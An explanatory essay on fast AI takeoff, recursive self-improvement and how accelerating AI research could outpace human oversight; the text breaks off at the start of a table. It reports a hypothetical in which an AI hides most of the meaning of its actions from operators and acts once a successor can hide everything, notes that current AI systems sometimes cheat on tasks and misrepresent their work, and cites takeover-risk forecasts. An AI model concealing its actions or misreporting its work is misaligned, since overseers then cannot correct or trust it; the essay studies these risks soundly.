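# Reduced human input during a fast AI takeoff, and what it means for oversight

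## The claim and the argument behind it

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would last, and guesses run from minutes to decades. The length matters for safety because developers mostly make AI systems safe by trial and error. They build a system, watch what it does, find the faults and train it again. A fast takeoff, lasting days to months, would be too short for institutions to respond at their usual pace, and it might be too short for trial and error as well. In that case, people would have little time to give feedback and to notice and correct mistakes while AI was improving, so whatever makes AI safe would have to be in place before takeoff began.

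The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement: AI systems design and build better successors, which then do the same. If each round speeds up the next, the result is an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, treats this as a near-term possibility. In its account, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. The paper concentrates on software because a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

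An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, and misaligned otherwise. Training may produce something close to the intended goal but different from it, such as a tendency to give answers that look right instead of answers that are right. A system can therefore be misaligned without being hostile or broken.

The best-known technique for making a model behave as its developers intend is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text. People read pairs of its answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the developers fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and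 if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88 per cent. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This way, a fairly small number of human judgements can guide a very large amount of training.

The technique has known faults. Reviewers sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and the reward model learns that preference. Training can also lead the language model to produce answers that score highly but that no person would like, because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Developers address both faults by examining the language model's outputs, collecting new comparisons where it misbehaves, and training again. People therefore have to supply the training signal and also notice when it was wrong, and the second job is harder to do quickly.

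Gains in capability depend less on people. According to Chan and colleagues, recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed, which a computer can often check. No such check exists for whether an answer is what the user would have wanted on reflection.

### From Good to Christiano

The British statistician I. J. Good made most of the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He reasoned that people could have a sufficiently capable machine design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person,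 however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones and would leave human intelligence far behind.

Discussions of the subject usually include this passage, as the technology site Gizmodo remarks, but often without its ending. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good favoured building it and thought human survival depended on doing so early. About the later machines that ultraintelligent machines would design, Good asked only, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

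Good's account gives no timescale. Time became the issue in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Yudkowsky based his argument on simple calculus. If a constant effort adds m units of improvement a year, ability after t years is y = m·t, a straight line. If a system improves itself, its rate of progress depends on the ability it has already reached, so dy/dt = m·y and ability follows the compound-interest curve e^(m·t). Human research already yields something like exponential progress, even though human brains stay the same. Yudkowsky argued that if the improving product did the research itself, the curve should either bend sharply upward or flatten as improvements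 stopped yielding further improvements. Smooth growth on a human timescale would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which seemed unlikely.

In the following day's post, Yudkowsky drew a conclusion about oversight that is already close to the modern claim: "You can't count on warning, or time to react." The comparison was to a sphere of plutonium just past the point at which its chain reaction sustains itself on prompt neutrons alone. Each generation of neutrons is only 1.0006 times the size of the one before, yet output can double in a tenth of a second, because well over a thousand generations fit into that time. Growth can be fast even when the gain per step is tiny, if the steps come quickly enough. On problems of this kind, Yudkowsky wrote, people cannot "trust to luck and later correction", and the first superintelligence would need careful crafting.

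Hanson thought this scenario was unlikely, but likely enough that somebody should work on it. Useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these insights usually come from a big community of builders and users. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team did not take over, even though it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

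Hanson counted three occasions, the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry, on which growth became a hundred or more times faster within a comparatively short time, and he expected any future acceleration to be another such jump. People often cite him as the sceptic about speed, which is only half right, because his doubt was about whether a single project could outrun the rest of the world. Even a jump shared by the whole world would leave everyone short of time.

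In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. According to the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff in his scheme lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Duration matters because it limits what people can do during the takeoff. A slow takeoff leaves time to adapt and respond. In a fast one, according to a reader's 2020 summary of the book, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", and humanity's fate depends on preparations already made. Few legislatures could pass a law in two months, yet a takeoff of that length counts as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

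Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, proposed a different test in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff would therefore include a few years of growth at about 19 per cent a year before the first year of 100 per cent growth. At 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Historical precedent favours a slow takeoff. AI Impacts found that every doubling of output since 3000 BC followed a doubling over a period four times as long, though some earlier doublings did not.

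Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought that a worse version of anything is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much. Very powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through Christiano's essay line by line, and Yudkowsky rejected the step from similar technology to similar impact. He pointed out that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also expected regulation and habit to keep weaker AI from showing up much in economic statistics, so that output would grow at about 5 per cent a year until catastrophe struck. On that view, Christiano's test would register a takeoff only after it was over.

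Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on probabilities than their heated exchange suggests. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten. His slow takeoff is also slow only by comparison, since the world economy could double in four years and then again in one.

### Speed, jumps and starting dates

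Much of the confusion in this debate comes from people also using "fast" to describe takeoffs that are merely sudden or soon.

Speed is how much capability grows per unit of time, while a discontinuity is a jump that nobody could have extrapolated from the earlier trend. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes continuity as a measure of surprise and allows for fast takeoffs without jumps and slow ones with them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast, continuous takeoff to Mount Everest, whose face is steep even though every point on it is only a little higher than the point a millimetre away. It discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes, without a jump, from 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within a further year.

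Onset is the date at which takeoff begins, and "short timelines" means an early onset. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers take "slow takeoff" to mean a distant one, and it suggests "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case, which it associates with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it and that a takeoff that starts soon is more likely to be slow. The second claim usually rests on what CeSIA calls hardware overhang. If chips accumulate before anyone has the software to use them well, the first powerful AI can run in very many copies at once.

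These properties threaten oversight in different ways. Speed reduces the human attention available for each step of progress. An early onset leaves less time to prepare, which matters most to those who expect no chance to do more once takeoff begins. When progress is continuous, developers can try safety measures on weaker systems with some confidence that the results will carry over to stronger ones, but after a jump they have much less reason to expect that.

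Continuous progress does not guarantee good evidence either. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that could hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, because it would get caught. Perhaps two hours later, its successor can hide everything, so it acts. Ability rose smoothly over those two hours, but the behaviour the operators could see changed all at once.

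### The argument in premises

Human input means the labels, reviews, judgements and decisions that people contribute during an AI system's development.

1. AI capabilities may rise very fast.
2. Human input does not speed up with them, so each unit of progress receives less of it.
3. Finding and fixing misalignment needs human input during the rise.
4. Nothing else can replace that input in time.
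5. Nobody will slow the rise.

Conclusion: methods that rely on correction along the way fail, so developers must secure safety beforehand.

The conclusion is that safety has to be secured beforehand, if it can be secured at all. Yudkowsky's 2008 posts illustrate how demanding that could be. The only trajectory he thought could end well was one in which programmers understood intelligence deeply enough to build a mind whose changes to itself were provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic. The mind would also have to hold back from any improvement that outran the checks on its goals.

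The "may" in premise 1 also applies to the conclusion. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff Christiano's one chance in three, and gives each later premise an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold. The conclusion then has a probability of about 14 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is only illustrative, but it shows how a person can find every step plausible, doubt the conclusion, and still think it likely enough to plan for.

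If premise 1 is false, trial and error can go on much as it does now. Gradualists reject the premise, including Christiano, who puts the chance that it is false at two in three. So do people who expect research to run into obstacles. Chan and colleagues list several such obstacles, including diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months however clever the researchers are. They still conclude from the mixed evidence that an explosion could happen. The two sides are not sharply divided, because a two-year takeoff would not meet the definition of "fast" but could still leave reviewers badly behind.

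Fewer people openly dispute premise 2 than any other premise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues for it with a thought experiment in which the past century's technology arrived at its actual pace, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is equivalent to technology advancing ten times faster while people stay at their normal speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev. In AI development, the same factor would compress a year's progress at today's pace into about five weeks, so a team that now has a year to study a year's worth of new behaviour would have only those five weeks.

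The argument holds only if human input can't keep up, even when companies hire more reviewers or save the ones they have for the few decisions that matter. The Forethought paper says AI advisers might help people decide better, but predicts that human brains and institutional schedules will remain the limit.

Without premise 3, humans would still have less input, but the loss would be harmless. Optimists about alignment reject the premise because they think a system with the right aims will pass them on to its successors, or that serious faults will show up in weaker systems before the takeoff. Current practice is some evidence against them. When users find a way to talk a model out of its safety rules, developers fix the flaw in the next version, and CeSIA points out that in a fast takeoff they might have to fix every such flaw before release. Chan and colleagues add that people who drop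 out of the research lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems. There is a separate dispute about how much can go wrong before correction becomes impossible, and the answer depends on what people can learn from early mistakes.

Many people working on safety at AI companies hope to defeat premise 4 through scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise systems that outperform them, usually with help from other AI systems. Some would go further and hand nearly all safety work to AI. If AI reviewers can work as fast as AI researchers, a shortage of human hours need not mean a shortage of review. Chan and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, accept that AI could speed up safety research, and that threats and defences might keep pace with each other in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. But they also call the reliable use of AI for oversight an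 unsolved problem. The words "in time" matter because an AI overseer can't replace people during the takeoff if they have good reason to trust it only afterwards.

Unlike the other premises, premise 5 forecasts what a small number of companies and governments will choose to do, and they can make it false by choosing differently. People who want to pace AI development may accept the rest of the argument and treat it as their best reason for a slowdown. But a slowdown needs preparation too. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to work out in advance how to steer or constrain one and have the measures ready. Anyone who rejects premise 5 must therefore still accept part of the conclusion, which is that measures have to be in place before the rise begins, even if they only slow it.

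## How fast capabilities could grow

Whether a takeoff could be fast depends largely on how much AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. AI systems already do a large part of that work, including most of the coding at leading companies. People dispute whether each improvement brings the next one sooner.

### The software feedback loop

A developer trains a model that can do some research tasks, such as writing training code or running experiments, and runs many copies of it alongside the human staff. This larger workforce finds software improvements, such as a training method that reaches the same result with half the computing power. The developer uses these improvements to build a more capable model or to run more copies of the old one on the same chips. Either way, the workforce grows again without any new chips, and the cycle repeats.

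AI could greatly expand the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it holds only if a model as good as a top researcher costs no more to run than today's models.

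How much such a workforce would achieve depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Chan and colleagues write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour, and they model progress as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Once AI does all the research, research labour E grows in proportion to software quality A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio r = λ/β is the "returns to research effort", the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

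If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, for example, each doubling of software quality takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, so progress continues but slows down. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

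Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues average the underlying exponents, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training roughly every 4.5 months. From that starting pace, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, and progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

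The 17 months start when AI does all the research, not now. The calculation also holds r constant and ignores every other obstacle. If the doublings continued for ever, each shorter than the last, they would take about 19 months in total, at which point the equation gives infinite software quality. But software must eventually approach physical limits, where r falls below 1, so the equation can describe only the early part of a rise.

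Its inputs are also uncertain. The 90 per cent credible intervals for r in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two extend below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with a loop that fizzles out. The average λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, and most models of this kind cap λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months.

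Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers in a field as a stand-in for research labour, and they warn in their subtitle that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize". Computing power also grew quickly in the years the data cover, so some apparent software gains may have needed bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

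### Four sources of friction

Diminishing returns are already part of r, but there is a more direct way to test whether AI has begun to overcome them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The paper assumes that the efficiency of AI software and the resources going into research have both been tripling every year, so tripling research effort triples efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself with no other help, those seven points must triple research effort, which means roughly 15 per cent more effort per point.

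The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, or about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

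In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak for a runaway, but still expects very rapid progress. Much of the difference between that estimate and the comparison of 9 per cent with a threshold of 15 may depend on whether the engineers' reported fourfold gain is accurate. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and with those figures the loop would need to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger. The comparison could also overstate the shortfall, since one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent per point, and the loop would already have passed it on the engineers' figure.

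A second friction is computing power. Researchers have to test most ideas by training models, so adding many AI researchers would be of limited use if each idea needed its own large experiment. They could keep making progress if they could make up for scarce chips by designing and choosing experiments better. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this question using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing power to researchers when their pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. Above 1, the two can largely replace each other, while at 0 extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing.

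Whitfill and Wu first estimated 2.58. When they replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, they got −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0. The estimates differ because leading models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. Better software does not obviously help here, since it makes experiments and frontier training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

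Each of these estimates is based on only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research used one third as much computing power as training in every company and every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The regression would still be valid if the true ratio were different but constant, but with estimates this far apart, it is doubtful that anyone knows whether it was constant.

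A compute bottleneck might still allow a fast takeoff. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies a formula that economists often use for inputs that complement each other. With one common choice of its parameter, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. At that limit, a year's progress at today's pace would take about 12 days, leaving people much less time to review it.

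AI may be unable to do some research tasks for a long time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a large set of complementary tasks. It distinguishes progress in capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. In this model, many copies of a weak AI cannot replace a strong one, just as no number of first-year students could replace an exceptional researcher.

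The tasks left to people limit total research capacity. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then unlimited computing power raises capacity by a factor of (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, the ceiling is about six times human capacity when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do nine tenths, so large gains do not require full automation. Greater AI capability raises the ceiling, but approaching it also requires AI efficient enough to provide sufficient automated labour. An explosion requires the returns on both capability and efficiency to exceed 1.

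Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations. That figure reflects uncertainty about how quickly software is becoming more efficient. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so an explosion is less likely than it estimates if computing power is scarce.

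Finally, some steps take time, such as training a leading model, which can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth depends heavily on the generation time, which is the time one round of the feedback loop takes. Suppose the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into four years, and ability can grow without limit by a fixed date. If every round takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, and ability cannot grow without limit by any fixed date as long as the gain per round is finite.

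Growth can still be extremely fast. Under an artificial rule in which each generation adds the square of its own ability, ability starting at 2 rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806 in nine months. Ord concludes that growth faster than exponential but without a vertical asymptote is the default case for a strong feedback loop. Long training runs would give people regular intervals to examine a model, but each new model could be much more capable than the one they had just examined. Ord points out that such jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the harmful effects of AI systems of intermediate power.

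Training time is another reason to doubt the r model's timetable, in which the ninth doubling takes only about 16 days. A developer that needed a three-month run for every new model could keep to that schedule only if each run produced several doublings. The developer could instead keep improving the same model after its initial training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

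### Current measurements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives skilled people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the length, in human time, of the tasks it completes with a 50 per cent success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons were about a fifth as long at an 80 per cent success rate, and models did much worse on messy, loosely structured tasks.

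The time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of tasks they can complete measured by how long the tasks take people, now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has reached as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had already found tenfold annual growth and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The doubling time showed no sign of a slowdown by November. In about nine months, if the trend holds, models will be able to complete tasks that take a person a month of full-time work.

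The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This uncertainty also makes the horizons hard to forecast. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this much too low because a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November estimate of 27 hours was close to the original prediction, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

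Much less progress is visible where a computer cannot check the answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on only three metrics, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, areas that developers have deliberately targeted.

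Results on AI research itself are mixed. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper, which passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They call it an early proof of concept and note that workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference. AI systems have also found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will work. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

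AI may therefore speed up some parts of research much more than others. An uneven feedback loop like this could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model development that are easy to check, until the parts it can't improve limit overall progress.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had predicted something like this in March. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that runaway progress needs a closed, self-amplifying loop that loses no efficiency as it runs, and that friction will undermine all three conditions. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's test error, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together. In the later stages of training, most of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the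 model elsewhere. Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, made the related objection in September 2026 that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as making progress faster. If coding takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. A company could truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code even if its models were improving at much the same rate as before.

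The best way to meet that objection is to measure the rate of improvement. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building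 AI* (2026). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version of the same document to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

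A doubled pace is strong evidence against the simplest form of Narayanan's objection, at least for tasks with clear answers. It is weaker evidence for an explosion, because at this stage a one-off doubling would look the same as the start of an explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to fully automate AI research considerably sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Anthropic's research sped up even though its computing power grew no faster than before, which rules out the strictest versions of the compute bottleneck. The bottleneck could still take effect later, a possibility Davidson always considered more plausible.

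### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters' expectations have moved quickly. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (the amount of hardware combined with the efficiency of the software) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, gave an 8 per cent chance. By May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

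METR's report on Anthropic pushed several forecasts further in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The doubled pace also came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI research automates itself and superintelligence follows. The group has since updated its timelines, and Davidson describes it as more bullish than he is about an intelligence explosion.

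Paul Christiano, who made the case for a slow takeoff in a 2018 essay, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. His forecast of the risk and its timing is consistent with either a sudden rise in capabilities or a gradual one that has already begun.

Davidson estimates that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster, even if it never accelerated beyond that. A year's progress would then take four to six months. This pace is much slower than the r model's five weeks and doesn't depend on any of the contested assumptions about runaway growth, but Davidson still says "we can't handle that".

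## What human input is, and how speed reduces it

Research at two or three times today's pace would leave people behind only if they could not contribute two or three times as much. That depends on what they contribute. The web pages a model learns from do not count as human input, because their writers were not judging the system or deciding anything about it. An engineer who writes an automatic test contributes once, however many times a computer runs it.

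### Input before, during and after training

Before training, people specify goals. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models towards values it has set out in a document it calls a constitution. People also set goals for single projects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which AI agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent in a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, but one problem and one rubric were still enough to direct a great deal of research. Speed reduces this kind of input least, because a document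 of fixed length can guide any amount of training. However, the people who write it have to anticipate what will go wrong.

During training, crowd workers choose between a model's answers, evaluate its safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, while researchers look at what the model does as it learns. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of training episodes. An earlier Claude model summarised them and rated how concerning each one was, and several researchers read summaries and related records at many points during training. More training means more to review, so a faster pace affects human input most at this stage.

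Between model generations, people decide whether to let staff use the new model, whether to release it, and whether to start the next training run. A few senior people make these decisions in a short time, but the evidence they rely on takes many others much longer to collect.

After a model is deployed, users, staff and outside researchers report problems, sometimes for a reward, and developers use the reports when building the next version. People find rare faults only if they use a model for long enough, so a company that replaced its model every few weeks would learn less from each model.

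### The oversight gap

Human input is not the same thing as oversight. A reviewer who approves a change without reading it contributes input but almost no oversight, and a good monitoring tool might add oversight without taking up anyone's time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, supply terms for the difference. People have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. Oversight demand is the amount the process needs, achieved oversight is the amount people actually exercise, and

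oversight gap = oversight demand − achieved oversight

Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and tools available for oversight. It limits how much oversight a company can achieve, but the company may leave it unused to save money or out of negligence. Oversight has no agreed unit, so nobody can yet put numbers into the equation.

Automation could narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to supervise, though they may spend it making models more capable, which raises the demand for oversight again. AI agents leave logs and written reasoning that can make their work easier to audit than a person's. A company can also watch them continuously, which employees would not accept. AI could help build better oversight tools, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes. Chan and colleagues compare automation to high-level programming languages, which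 let people write much more complex software than they could in machine-level code and still get roughly the behaviour they intended.

The same automation could raise the demand for oversight. AI researchers may make more errors than human researchers, and they produce more code, experiments and decisions to check. Each decision may also have higher stakes, since the next model up for approval could be a bigger jump in capability than any so far. Meanwhile, achieved oversight could fall. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who stay may lose their detailed knowledge of the code. People also get careless when they hurry, and some results may rest on mathematics that nobody on the staff knows.

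The comparison with programming languages is the best case for optimism, but it depends on how far people can trust the system that carries out their high-level instructions. Compilers, which turn high-level code into machine code, rarely make mistakes. Current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, as Chan and colleagues report in their paper on intelligence explosions, so people still have to check the lower-level work these systems do.

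Companies could find out which way the gap is moving. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that they track how much time researchers spend on oversight, list the actions AI systems may take without approval, and record defects in random samples of AI-generated work. For each defect, they would note how closely people had reviewed the work and how long the defect took to find. If defects become more common while the level of review stays the same, demand for oversight has probably risen. The count leaves out defects nobody has found, so a low count is only weakly reassuring.

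### Time, people and understanding

Three things can reduce human input per unit of progress, and only one of them is speed. Let N be the number of reviewers and h the hours each spends on review in a year. Let s be the pace of progress as a multiple of today's, and q the understanding a reviewer gains per hour, again relative to today. The effective hours of review behind each year's worth of progress, at today's pace, are then

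N × h × q / s

A rise in s reduces the total even if the reviewers work as they did before. N depends on companies' choices. They might cut staff once AI can do most of the work, but Chan and colleagues point out that headcount could hold steady or even grow until automation is complete, because AI makes each person more productive, and so more valuable, while some tasks still need people.

Human understanding per hour can fall whether a takeoff is fast or slow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the problem to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are worst prepared when they have to step in. Somebody overseeing an AI agent has to follow its plan, remember what it has already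 done and foresee the consequences of its next step. Under that load, people take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position, and some of their evidence comes from different activities, such as essay writing. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied code review, which is more relevant here. It found that reviewers approved more AI-written code and commented less on it as they gained experience, though the code may have improved over the same period.

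### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical company, 1,000 people each spend ten hours a week on review. The figures are invented except for the tenfold pace, which comes from the model of accelerating research with returns above 1.

| Situation | Hours of review per year's worth of progress |
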